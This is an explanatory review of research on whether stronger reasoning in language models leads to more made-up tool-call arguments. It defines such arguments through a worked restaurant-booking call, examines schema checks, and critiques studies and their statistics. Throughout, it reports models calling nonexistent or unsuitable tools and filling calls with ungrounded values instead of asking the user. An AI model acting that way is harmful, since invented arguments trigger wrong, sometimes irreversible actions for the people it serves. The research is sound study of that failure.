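# Do stronger reasoning models invent more tool-call arguments?

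## Tool calls, their arguments, and what counts as a hallucinated one

On its own, a large language model can only generate text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary software that can search a database, edit a file, send an email or book a flight. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. The harness is the software around the model that provides the tools, checks the model's calls and runs them.

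A tool call is structured output in which the model names a tool and supplies the arguments to run it with, such as a date, a file path or an account number. The model generates these arguments the same way it generates any other text, so it can make them up, and researchers call made-up output a hallucination. While a reader may catch a hallucinated sentence in an essay, a hallucinated argument becomes the input to a program that then runs. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that such a call can set off irreversible operations on real systems. Whether models that reason better produce more or fewer of these arguments depends a good deal on what counts as made up and what "reasoning better" means.

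### From schema to execution

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application, not the model, runs the code with the arguments in that call, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call. For each tool, the interface inserts only a schema into the model's instructions, as text. The schema gives the tool's name, a description, the names and types of its arguments, and which arguments are required.

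Take the request "Book a table at Rossi's for Friday" and a tool with the following schema:

```
book_table: reserve a table at a restaurant
  restaurant_id   string    the restaurant's identifier in the booking system
  date            string    YYYY-MM-DD
  time            string    HH:MM, 24-hour clock
  party_size      integer   number of guests
  all four required; no other arguments allowed
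```

The request determines only one of the four arguments, the date, and only if the model has the current date. It names the restaurant but doesn't give its identifier, and it omits the hour and the number of guests. A good assistant would look up the identifier with a search tool, if it has one, and ask the user for the rest. Abstention means declining to call a tool, or asking the user, when a correct call is impossible. A model can abstain only if the harness allows it. OpenAI's interface makes tool calls optional by default, but a developer can force a call to a particular tool, and the model must then produce arguments whether or not the user supplied them.

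Suppose the user adds "at 19:30" in a second message, and the model, without looking anything up, returns this:

```
book_table(restaurant_id="rossi_001", date="2026-10-09",
           time="19:00", party_size=2, notify=true)
```

Only one of the five arguments, the date "2026-10-09", is sound. Nobody wrote that date, but the model can infer that the coming Friday is the 9th if the harness has told it that today is Wednesday 7 October 2026. Without today's date in the context, the argument would be a guess.

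The identifier "rossi_001" is an ungrounded argument value. The argument name and type are valid, and the string looks like something a booking system might use, but neither the conversation nor any tool result contains or implies it. A party size of 2 is equally ungrounded, though it is a more plausible guess because many bookings are for two. That plausibility makes it more troublesome. A booking system will probably reject an identifier it has no record of, and the error message gives the model a chance to recover. But a table for two is a valid booking, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the party of six arrives on Friday.

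The key "notify" is an invented argument name because the schema doesn't define it. The time is miscopied rather than invented, because the user said 19:30 and the model put 19:00 in the call.

A hallucinated argument is one whose name is not in the schema or whose value has no support in the context. Incorrect arguments are a wider category that includes any departure from the right answer, whether the model invented the value, miscopied it or misread the request. The miscopied hour is a borderline case because the context supports a different time, and most tests cannot distinguish this kind of slip from an invention.

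### What a schema check catches

A harness can compare each call with the schema before running it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives a short algorithm for this check. It rejects a call if the tool's name is not on the list of tools, the call contains a key that the schema does not declare, a required key is missing, or a value has the wrong type or falls outside a permitted set or range. In the Rossi's call, the check catches "notify" but passes the other four arguments, three of which are wrong.

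No refinement of the check would help with those three. Iyer explains why for a related case, in which a model fills one tool's arguments with material meant for another. If the borrowed arguments fit the schema, the call is indistinguishable from a valid one, and only knowledge of what the user intended could expose it. The same is true of "rossi_001", which is a string where the schema asks for a string. The classification has no class for a value that fits the right tool but has no source. It defines a "hallucinated argument" as an undeclared key or a missing required one.

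Vendors offer a stronger form of the check, constrained decoding, which they sell as strict mode. It blocks any token that would break the schema while the model is generating the call. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this guarantees that the tool name is valid and that the input follows the schema. In Anthropic's example, a booking system needs a whole number of passengers, and strict mode ensures that the call contains the number 2 where the model might otherwise write "two" or "2" as text. Strict mode guarantees only the form of the input, so the number 2 would still pass if the user never said how many people were travelling.

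Strict mode can even make it harder for a model to leave an unknown argument blank. OpenAI's version requires developers to mark every field as required and to forbid extra keys, so a model can leave an argument empty only if the developer has allowed null as one of its types. Once a model starts writing the `book_table` call above, it has to supply an integer for `party_size`, so it can abstain only before that point, by not making the call.

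Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry for when the model "invents tool parameters". It covers keys that are not in the schema, for which it recommends strict mode, and values outside a fixed list of options. A schema check can detect both, so following the advice will eliminate errors like "notify". It will not eliminate invented values like "rossi_001", which fit the schema.

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 of its 120,801 calls, about 8%, as hallucinated. Only 12.71% of the hallucinated calls broke the tool's schema, so a schema check would miss most of them. A far larger group, 36.15%, gave the file editor a wrong path, which is still a well-formed string. Much of the remainder was Python code that tried to import modules or use symbols that were not there, which stretches the notion of an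 argument. The count also leaves out the most worrying cases, wrong values that run without an error, because the researchers drew their candidates from calls that failed or that the harness rejected.

Models also regularly produce wrong argument values in tests outside coding. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) breaks down the errors in tool calls by many models and reports that most consistently produce both values of the wrong type and values that are simply incorrect. Strict mode would remove the type errors.

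### Where researchers draw the line

Studies define "hallucination" differently, so the word is a poor guide to what each one measured. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to errors in tool use, uses the term only for calls to tools that do not exist, and classes argument faults as key errors or value errors. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply it only to argument names outside the schema, which stop the tool from running. They have separate labels for missing information, values in the wrong format, optional settings the user never mentioned (such as a cap on the number of results), and "task deviation", where a value departs from the user's request but the call appears to succeed. Shan and colleagues count a call as hallucinated if it assumes something false about the environment. By that standard, "rossi_001" would not be a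 hallucination if the booking system contained it, even if it belonged to a different restaurant.

The most confusing term is "tool hallucination". It usually means calling a tool that does not exist or cannot do the task. This is an error in choosing the tool, and it may not involve an invented argument. Qi and colleagues use the term for both this error and invented arguments. A rise in tool hallucination therefore does not by itself show a rise in hallucinated arguments.

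Ungrounded values are harder to identify, because someone has to decide what counts as support. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest rule, that an argument's value must appear explicitly in the conversation. The benchmark has 109 conversations in which human annotators played both user and assistant and wrote the correct tool calls. A second language model judged every argument by this rule. If the user names a city and the call contains its airport's code, the argument counts as hallucinated.

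Under this rule, the calls that human annotators wrote as correct answers score only 83.1% valid. Some of the missing 17% may be mistakes by the judge, which Alkhouli and colleagues concede is fallible, and some is presumably sound inference, as in the airport-code example. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72.4%. That score is better compared with the human 83.1%, a gap of about 11 points, than read as a hallucination rate of 27.6%. A model that reasons more from its context will write more values that nobody stated, and a judge that requires explicit mention will mark them all invalid, even when the reasoning is sound.

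Comparing calls with a reference answer, as Qi and colleagues do, produces different errors. This method accepts the inferred date if the reference has the same one. It also accepts a party size of 2 whenever the reference has 2, even though the model had no grounds for it. The verdicts on the Rossi's call are as follows.

| Argument | What it is | Schema check | Must appear in the conversation (Alkhouli and colleagues) | Must match a reference (Qi and colleagues) |
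|---|---|---|---|---|
| date = 2026-10-09 | sound inference | passes | hallucinated | correct |
| restaurant_id = rossi_001 | ungrounded value | passes | hallucinated | wrong, barring luck |
| party_size = 2 | plausible guess | passes | hallucinated | correct if the reference is also 2 |
| notify = true | invented name | caught | hallucinated | invented name |
| time = 19:00 | miscopied value | passes | hallucinated | wrong value |

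### Three meanings of "stronger reasoning"

The term "stronger reasoning model" is also unclear. It can mean a larger or generally more capable model, or one trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers usually do this training by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, or by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The term can also mean the same model with its thinking mode switched on or its reasoning budget raised, which is the number of tokens it may use for reasoning before it acts.

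Anthropic's documentation has examples of two of these. Of the three Claude models discussed here, Opus is the most capable, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, if a request lacks a required argument, Opus is much more likely to notice and ask, while Sonnet may fill in something reasonable. Asked "What's the weather?" with no place given, Sonnet might call the weather tool with "New York, NY". Anthropic's *Define tools* also recommends Opus for ambiguous queries and warns that Haiku models may infer missing parameters. These passages compare different models, but Anthropic's overview also compares Sonnet under two conditions, saying that it is more likely to ask when prompted to think first.

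Both remarks suggest that stronger reasoning means fewer guesses, but they are a vendor's advice to customers, include no figures, and don't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

A result for one meaning of "stronger reasoning" need not hold for another, because the comparisons hold different things fixed. Two models of different grades can differ in size, training data and method all at once, so a gap between them does not show that reasoning caused it. Reasoning training changes the model's weights, so its effects on tool use may persist even when the model writes no reasoning. A longer reasoning budget leaves the weights unchanged. Training a model to reason could therefore make its tool calls worse, while letting the trained model think for longer makes them better.

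### Error rates and their denominators

Qi and colleagues, whose experiments with renamed tools supply the notation, split the errors into two stages. The tool-selection hallucination rate (TSHR) covers the choice of tool:

$$\text{TSHR} = \frac{\text{requests where the model picks a nonexistent or wrong tool}}{\text{all requests}}$$

The tool-usage hallucination rate (TUHR) covers the arguments, and only for calls that got the tool right:

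$$\text{TUHR} = \frac{\text{right-tool calls with at least one argument error}}{\text{right-tool calls}}$$

With the same denominator, the argument-name rate (ANHR) counts calls that contain an invented name, and the argument-value rate (AVHR) counts calls with a value under a valid name that differs from the reference. A call fails overall if the tool is wrong, or if the tool is right and an argument is not:

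$$\text{overall rate} = \text{TSHR} + (1 - \text{TSHR}) \times \text{TUHR}$$

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had a TSHR of 18.4% and a TUHR of 14.6% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. At those rates, it would pick the wrong tool on 184 of 1,000 requests and make an argument error in about 119 of the remaining 816 calls. That makes 303 failures, or 30.3%. Adding the two percentages would give 33%, which is too high because the argument rate applies only to calls that use the right tool.

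The same model had an ANHR of 8.3% and an AVHR of 7.2%. They sum to 15.5%, more than the TUHR of 14.6%, because TUHR counts a call with both faults only once. ANHR includes only invented names, while AVHR covers ungrounded, miscopied and misread values but excludes guesses that happened to be correct. A call that only omits a required argument adds to neither rate.

The reported error rate also depends on whether a study counts arguments, as Alkhouli and colleagues do, or calls, as TUHR does. If each argument independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a call with four arguments has an 18.5% chance of containing an error, so two studies can report 5% and 18.5% for the same behaviour.

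The denominator of TUHR is a bigger problem because it changes with the model. Imagine a test with 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones. A weaker model picks the right tool only on the easy requests and makes argument errors in 6 of those calls, for a TUHR of 10%. A stronger model picks the right tool on all 100, with argument errors in 3 of the easy calls and 12 of the hard ones, for a TUHR of 15%. The stronger model has the higher TUHR even though it makes half as many argument errors on the easy requests, where both models pick the right tool. Its overall error rate, which counts wrong tools as well as wrong arguments, is 15%, against 46% for the weaker model.

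To avoid this, Qi and colleagues repeat their comparison using only the requests where both versions of a model choose the right tool. This removes the distortion but also discards the requests that only one version could handle, which are likely to be harder.

Abstention also distorts the rate, and using the shared subset doesn't correct for it. A model that refuses every request, including answerable ones, makes no argument errors. The rate can also make a cautious model look worse than a careless one. For example, suppose two models each receive 100 booking requests that omit the party size. The first asks the user 90 times and guesses wrongly the other 10 times, so its TUHR is 100%. The second guesses every time and is right half the time, so its TUHR is 50%, but it makes 50 bad bookings instead of 10. To show this difference, a test has to include requests where the model should ask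 a question, and report how often the model made a call.

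## Experiments that train a model to reason and then test its tool use

The best-known evidence that reasoning harms tool use comes from a test in which the right response is always to call no tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to reason and found that it became far more likely to use tools that did not exist or did not fit the request. They posted a first version in October 2025 and presented the paper in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They used "stronger reasoning" to mean reasoning training or thinking mode, and they measured tool hallucination. Other researchers have trained models to reason before a call and then scored the call with its arguments, and their results mostly suggest that reasoning helps.

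### A benchmark where every call is a mistake

Yin and colleagues built their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, from 296 tools in an existing collection for testing the safety of agents. For each tool, they had ChatGPT-4o write a request that only that tool could fulfil, and then withheld the tool. In the no-tool task, the model gets no tools, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) is "You are a helpful assistant." In the distractor task, it gets an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. The model cannot fulfil the request in either task, so it should say that it lacks the right tool.

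A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses, and the hallucination rate is the share it flags. It is instructed to flag any response that claims the missing tool exists, uses it, answers the question directly, or tries to write a replacement tool. A response that only shows what a call would look like if the user had the tool is acceptable. Yin and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and report that "the vast majority" agreed with human judgement, so the judge's exact error rate is unknown.

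The judge doesn't assess arguments separately, and the published examples show that a response can count as a hallucination without containing an invented argument. In one, a user asks for a transfer of $500 from account ACC_001 to account ACC_002, and the model writes a call with exactly those values. The response counts as a hallucination because the transfer function doesn't exist. In another, a user asks for a restaurant's address, and the model makes up a street address without calling a tool. This also counts as a hallucination.

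A third example does contain a hallucinated argument. The user wants to change a car's route, but the only available tool updates the car's sensor calibration. The model calls that tool with "my_vehicle_id" as the vehicle identifier, an ungrounded value much like "rossi_001". But the judge would have flagged the call even with the car's real identifier, because the tool was wrong.

### Training on tool tasks, then on mathematics alone

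The first experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights. Yin and colleagues trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

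$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times. One attempt is right and earns 1, and the other three earn 0. The right attempt gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If the model answered "I can't work this out" in one of those three, that attempt would get the same −0.58 as a confident wrong answer.

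Yin and colleagues trained the model on SynTool, a synthetic set of problems that require several tools. They followed a published recipe called ReCall, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. The reward depends on how well the model completes the task. Over roughly 1,200 training steps, the average reward on held-out SynTool problems rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Over the same steps, the hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% on the no-tool task and from 54.7% to 100% on the distractor task.

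Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. They wanted to test whether training only on tool calls had simply taught the model to call tools everywhere. Its accuracy on held-out math problems improved over about 400 steps, and both hallucination rates rose again, which overfitting to tool data cannot explain.

It is less clear that the effect comes from reasoning itself. Every GSM8K problem has a numerical answer, and the reward is zero for any response that doesn't contain it. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that such training teaches a model always to produce an answer, and that the habit carries over to requests it should decline. The paper discusses the experiment but does not repeat it. Training a model on mathematics problems, some of which have no answer, and rewarding it for saying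 so could separate this habit from the effect of reasoning.

The reward may also matter when models are trained with tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), researchers tracked the number of rounds of tool calls while they trained models with a reward for the final outcome only. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number rose from 2.2 to 6.8, above what they considered a reasonable upper bound for the problems. They suspect the reward caused the rise because it gives the model no reason to limit its calls. The count does not measure whether the extra calls had invented arguments.

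### Distilled models and thinking modes

Yin and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in models that other developers had trained. They compared ordinary chat models with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ran two of Alibaba's later Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on. The table gives these results alongside those from the tool-training experiments.

| Model | Version | No-tool task | Distractor task |
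|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary chat model | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| | after tool training without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| | after tool training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled reasoning model | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary chat model | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| | distilled reasoning model | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
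| | thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| | thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The rate is higher with reasoning in every pair, but some pairs are better comparisons than others. Yin and colleagues compare the distilled Qwen model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but according to NVIDIA's model card, DeepSeek made the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics. The two models had different training before distillation, so the rise from 34.8% to 74.3% may be due as much to the mathematical base model as to the reasoning DeepSeek added.

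On the distractor task, the Llama pair provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning training increases hallucination, because the ordinary model already hallucinated on 295 of the 296 requests.

The Qwen3 comparisons are cleaner because the weights stay the same and only the thinking mode changes, but the differences are small. On the no-tool task, Qwen3-8B failed on 12 of 296 responses (4.1%) without thinking and 16 (5.4%) with it. If thinking had no effect, a standard test for two proportions puts the probability of a gap at least that large at about 44%. That test treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both modes received the same requests. A sharper test would look only at requests where the verdict changed. In the case most favourable to the hypothesis, thinking spoiled four responses and repaired none. Even if thinking had no effect, four changes would all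 go in the same direction one time in eight.

The same model's distractor results are much harder to attribute to chance. The rates of 36.2% and 56.8% correspond to 107 and 168 responses, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million such comparisons. For Qwen3-32B, the same test gives a probability of about 7.5% for the no-tool gap (15 responses against 26) and 32% for the distractor gap (138 against 150). Only one of the four Qwen3 comparisons therefore shows a clear difference from these counts alone, although item-by-item results might strengthen the evidence for the others.

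The distractor task also uses one system prompt for reasoning models and another for the rest, both printed in the paper's appendix. Both tell the model that it needs to "conduct function calling to get the information or perform the actions if needed", and neither mentions that it may decline. The reasoning version also tells the model to think first "and then conduct function calling". A model that follows this literally will make a call after thinking, whatever it concluded. The large gap for Qwen3-8B could therefore come from both the thinking and the wording. In the no-tool task, every model gets the same one-line prompt, so differences in wording can't explain the rise from 34.8% to 90.2%.

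### Removing the reasoning step from the training

The strongest experiment in the paper isolates the effect of written reasoning. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool with the same data, reward and settings, once requiring the model to write out its reasoning before acting and once having it call tools directly. Direct training raised the no-tool rate from 34.8% to 41.4%, not much more than chance could produce on 296 requests. Training with reasoning raised it to 90.2%.

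Both runs used the same reward, so its failure to credit abstention cannot alone explain the difference. But the model also learned more when trained with reasoning. Direct training raised the SynTool reward from 0.22 to 0.28, while training with reasoning raised it to 0.45. If hallucination increases with progress on tool tasks, the model trained with reasoning would hallucinate more even if reasoning itself had no effect.

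Rough arithmetic suggests that progress alone does not explain the difference between the runs. The no-tool rate rose by about 1.1 percentage points per 0.01 of reward in the direct run and by 2.4 in the reasoning run. This assumes a linear relationship, which nobody has established. A better test would compare the direct model with an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model, taken when its reward was also 0.28. It would also help to know how much the result varies between repeated runs, because the comparison gives only one figure for each regime.

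Yin and colleagues also tested whether reasoning training had made the model worse at following instructions in general. Its scores fell slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, much less than hallucination rose. But these tests measure compliance, and a model can become less likely to admit that it can't do something while still complying with most instructions.

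A third check, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), tests arguments more directly. The model has to complete a task over several exchanges, and it cannot do well if it regularly fills in the wrong arguments. Its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5. The training that made this model much worse at abstaining also made it better at completing tasks with tools, although it still failed more than three-quarters of them.

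The wording of the paper's central claim changed between versions. In the abstract on the conference's web page, which comes from an earlier text and does not mention the run without reasoning, Yin and colleagues say that they "demonstrate a causal relationship". In the published paper's abstract, they say that improved reasoning is "systematically associated with" more tool hallucination. The newer wording is more cautious than it needs to be for the two SynTool runs. These differed by design only in the reasoning step, so unless the runs happened to be unusual, requiring that step caused the higher rate in this model on this test. The distilled Qwen comparison is much weaker evidence of causation, because the two models differ in more than reasoning. The published paper still lists among its contributions evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning "inherently amplifies" tool hallucination,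 which is a broad claim to base on small open models from 2024 and 2025.

### Changes inside the model, and two attempted fixes

To find out what the training had changed, Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after it. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (identical):

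$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

$K$ and $L$ are tables that record how similar the model's representations of each pair of inputs are before and after training, and HSIC measures how closely the two tables vary together. CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on inputs like those in the training data, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests from the hallucination benchmark. The description of this drop changed from a collapse of tool-related representations in the earlier version to substantial drift in the published one.

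A further analysis in the appendix suggests that the damage is less specific to tools. In the model trained on SynTool, CKA in the first few layers fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 for both tool requests and GSM8K problems, even though the model had trained on tool tasks and not on mathematics. Neither analysis can show that this drift causes the hallucinations, because training changes activations in many ways, and most of those changes may have no bearing on whether a model responds that it lacks a tool.

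Yin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones. The difference was clearest in the later layers of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Scores there exceeded 0.14, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the separate components of each layer. These scores are hard to interpret because the preprint defines them as the share of responses that the classifier labels correctly, and always guessing the more common of two labels would score at least 0.5.

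Yin and colleagues then tried two fixes on the model trained with reasoning. The first added one sentence to the prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." It lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5% and the distractor rate from 100% to 98.9%. They conclude that prompting offers little help, but they tested a weak prompt. The added sentence does not forbid misusing the distractor, because the prompt explicitly provides that tool. It also comes after instructions that still tell the model to call functions. An instruction to say when no available tool fits the request would have been a better test.

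The second fix was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely. When the right tool was missing, the preferred response stated that it was missing, and the rejected one contained a made-up tool and output. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it correctly, and the rejected one was a refusal to help. DPO cut the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but the SynTool reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

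Yin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". One DPO run with one set of pairs can't establish that the loss is unavoidable, and DPO undid more of the harm than of the benefit. Compared with the original chat model, the repaired model kept about 52% of the gain in reward and 38% of the rise in the no-tool rate, so it was still more prone to tool hallucination.

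### Training studies in which the right tool is available

To learn whether reasoning training produces more hallucinated arguments, researchers have to give the model a usable tool and examine how it fills in the call, but few do so in detail. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) notes that BFCL includes argument correctness in a single score for the whole call, and that τ-bench, another common test, detects wrong arguments only through the final outcome of a task. A higher score on such tests means more calls without any error, but not necessarily fewer invented values.

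The experiment most similar to the one on SynTool produced Tool-N1, a pair of models from NVIDIA. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and required it to reason before each call, but their reward was much stricter about arguments. The model earned 1 if it used the required format and its call matched the reference in the tool's name and in every argument name and value, and 0 otherwise. In their example, a user asks about market trends in the United States, and a call with "us" as the market earns 1 while a call with "uk" earns 0. A call with an invented value therefore earns 0 unless the value happens to match the reference.

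The trained 7B model averaged 84.82% on BFCL, compared with 76.95% for the model before training, but this comparison probably overstates the improvement. On the "live" half of the test, which uses real-world requests, the reported score rises by 12.94 points, from 67.44% to 80.38%, but none of its four categories rises by more than 5.51 points. An average can't improve by more than its most improved part, so the scores before and after training probably cover different sets of requests. The category scores are more reliable. On live requests that need a single call, accuracy rose from 76.74% to 82.17% when one tool was available and from 74.93% to 80.44% when several were. Accuracy did not change on live requests that need several calls at once.

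To test what the reasoning contributed, Zhang and colleagues also removed the required reasoning format but kept the strict reward. Accuracy fell from 80.38% to 76.24% on live requests and from 89.25% to 87.63% on synthetic requests. Yin and colleagues performed nearly the same manipulation on the same starting model. In both studies, the model performed better with reasoning when it had a suitable tool, but only Yin and colleagues also tested it without one.

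Nothing in Tool-N1's training would have taught it to abstain from calling a tool. Zhang and colleagues discarded training examples with calls to tools missing from the list, and they instructed the model in the prompt to include a call in every reply. The BFCL categories they report also all require a call. Tool-N1 could therefore fill in arguments more accurately than its predecessor and still do badly on SimpleToolHalluBench.

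Distillation gave a smaller benefit in the same study. Using 5,518 examples, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct tool calls alone and another on the same calls preceded by DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The copy trained with reasoning scored 82.71%, compared with 81.47% for the other. Both copies started from the same model, unlike the distilled Qwen pair in *The Reasoning Trap*.

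Scores that depend on matching a reference can count a correct argument as an error because it is worded differently. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) sampled 249 calls that named the right tool but had arguments that did not match the reference. Of these, 50.2% merely phrased the value differently, and only 6.8% contained a wrong value. The paper also found that training on the exact targets taught models the expected phrasing. Part of any improvement in a matching score may therefore come from learning the reference's wording rather than from inventing fewer arguments.

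Some studies separate errors in arguments from errors in choosing the tool. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reflect on failed attempts, then classified the mistakes they still made on the first try. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights already chose tools well, and the training mainly taught them to get argument names and values right. The two smallest models improved little, if at all, on values. This is direct evidence that one form of reasoning training can reduce incorrect arguments, but those include miscopied and misread values as well as invented ones.

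*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) breaks down errors in a similar way for tasks that require a chain of calls. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reduced errors of every type, both in arguments and in the choice of tool, while fine-tuning on examples made models choose the wrong function considerably more often. The models had more trouble extracting values from the user's request than passing a result from one call to the next. These findings are about reinforcement learning rather than reasoning itself, because the breakdown does not compare training with and without a written reasoning step.

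The most favourable result for reasoning comes from *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026), in which researchers trained a model to write a reasoning segment before each call. On 240 test items, the model extracted every argument correctly and had a hallucination rate of zero. The researchers present this version as exploratory and recommend a different one for practical use. A perfect score on so few items also suggests that the test was easy for the model, so the result is weak evidence about harder requests.

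Reinforcement learning does not always increase invented tool calls either, at least in a system designed to prevent them. *ToolRLA* (2026) reduced them from about 8% to under 1%. It combined GRPO training with a full list of valid tools in every prompt, a check that rejected unknown names, and training examples in which the model recovered from such a rejection. The paper reports only the combined effect of these measures, so GRPO's contribution is unknown.

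At least one published case shows a model inventing an argument after reinforcement learning. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes a model trained with an earlier method, ToolRL, that added an "output_format" argument the tool did not have, after which a series of calls failed. A schema check catches this kind of invented argument name. A single case cannot show how often models invent arguments, and the researchers chose this one to illustrate the advantage of their own method, which lets a model try out a tool before relying on it.

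## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks before a call

Some experiments separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of reasoning training. Researchers run one model on one set of tasks, change only the reasoning budget, and compare the tool calls. The Qwen3 runs were a version of this with two settings, thinking mode off and on.

When the model and tasks are fixed, any systematic difference must come from the text the model writes before the call, or from how the experimenters start and stop it. The design can't show what reasoning training does, because an ordinary chat model may lose track of the task after 200 tokens of reasoning, while a model trained to reason may make good use of thousands.

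### Six budgets on the same 200 tasks

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind on tool calls. (This is a separate study from the one by Qi and colleagues on renamed tools.) The test used 200 tasks from a part of BFCL in which each request comes with two to four functions, and the model has to pick one and fill in its arguments. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller version of the 7B model in *The Reasoning Trap*.

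The model was prompted to respond immediately with a call when the budget was 0, and to think step by step within the limit when the budget was 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The program cut the reasoning off at the limit, mid-sentence if necessary, added a line announcing the function call, and let the model write the call. A call was correct if it named the right function and every argument matched an acceptable value.

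Accuracy rose from 44.0% with no reasoning to 64.0% with 32 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 25.0% with 256. In a finer sweep on 100 tasks, accuracy was highest, at 68% and 69%, with budgets of 8 and 16 tokens, about the length of a short sentence.

Qi repeated the test on two other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% with 32 tokens and 18.0% with 256. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, scored 29.5%, 86.0% and 66.5% at the same budgets. All three models did best with 32 tokens among the six main budgets, but only the Qwen models did worse with 256 tokens than with no reasoning.

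With a limit of 256 tokens, Phi-3-mini ended its reasoning early on 68% of tasks, while the Qwen models never did so at any budget. Qi concludes that the Qwen models had no natural stopping point to be pushed past, and that the collapse reflects poor reasoning. But a model can run out of useful things to write without producing the token that ends the text. The 7B model had already started writing the call in 46% of its 32-token traces. With a 256-token budget, a model that has reached that point writes at least 200 more tokens before the program prompts it for an answer.

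Qi ruled out one simpler explanation, that the models lost track of the required format during long reasoning. Repeating the format instructions just before the call raised accuracy at 32 tokens of reasoning but lowered it at 256, from 22% to 15% on 100 tasks.

### Wrong arguments in calls to the right function

For the 1.5B model, Qi separates errors in choosing a function from errors in the function's arguments. The table below shows the results as percentages of all 200 tasks. Qi doesn't report the last column, the tool-usage hallucination rate (TUHR), which is calculated from the other columns.

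| Reasoning budget | Correct | Function not on the list | Wrong function from the list | Right function, wrong argument | Argument errors among right-function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 31% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 33% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 40% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 36% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 52% |
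| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 51% |

The gain from 32 tokens of reasoning came from choosing the right function. Wrong function choices from the list almost disappeared, while calls with wrong arguments rose from 19.5% to 32.0% of tasks. Qi describes argument errors as decreasing here, which the figures contradict. Most of the rise occurred because the model reached the right function more often and so had more chances to get an argument wrong. Without reasoning, it reached the right function on 127 tasks and got an argument wrong on 39 of them. With 32 tokens, those numbers were 192 and 64. The error rate among those calls barely changed, from 31% to 33%, so brief reasoning had little effect on argument accuracy.

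The fairest comparison in the table is between 32 and 64 tokens, because the number of calls to the right function is nearly the same (192 and 193). Argument errors rose from 64 to 77. Assuming the two sets of calls are independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time even if reasoning length had no effect.

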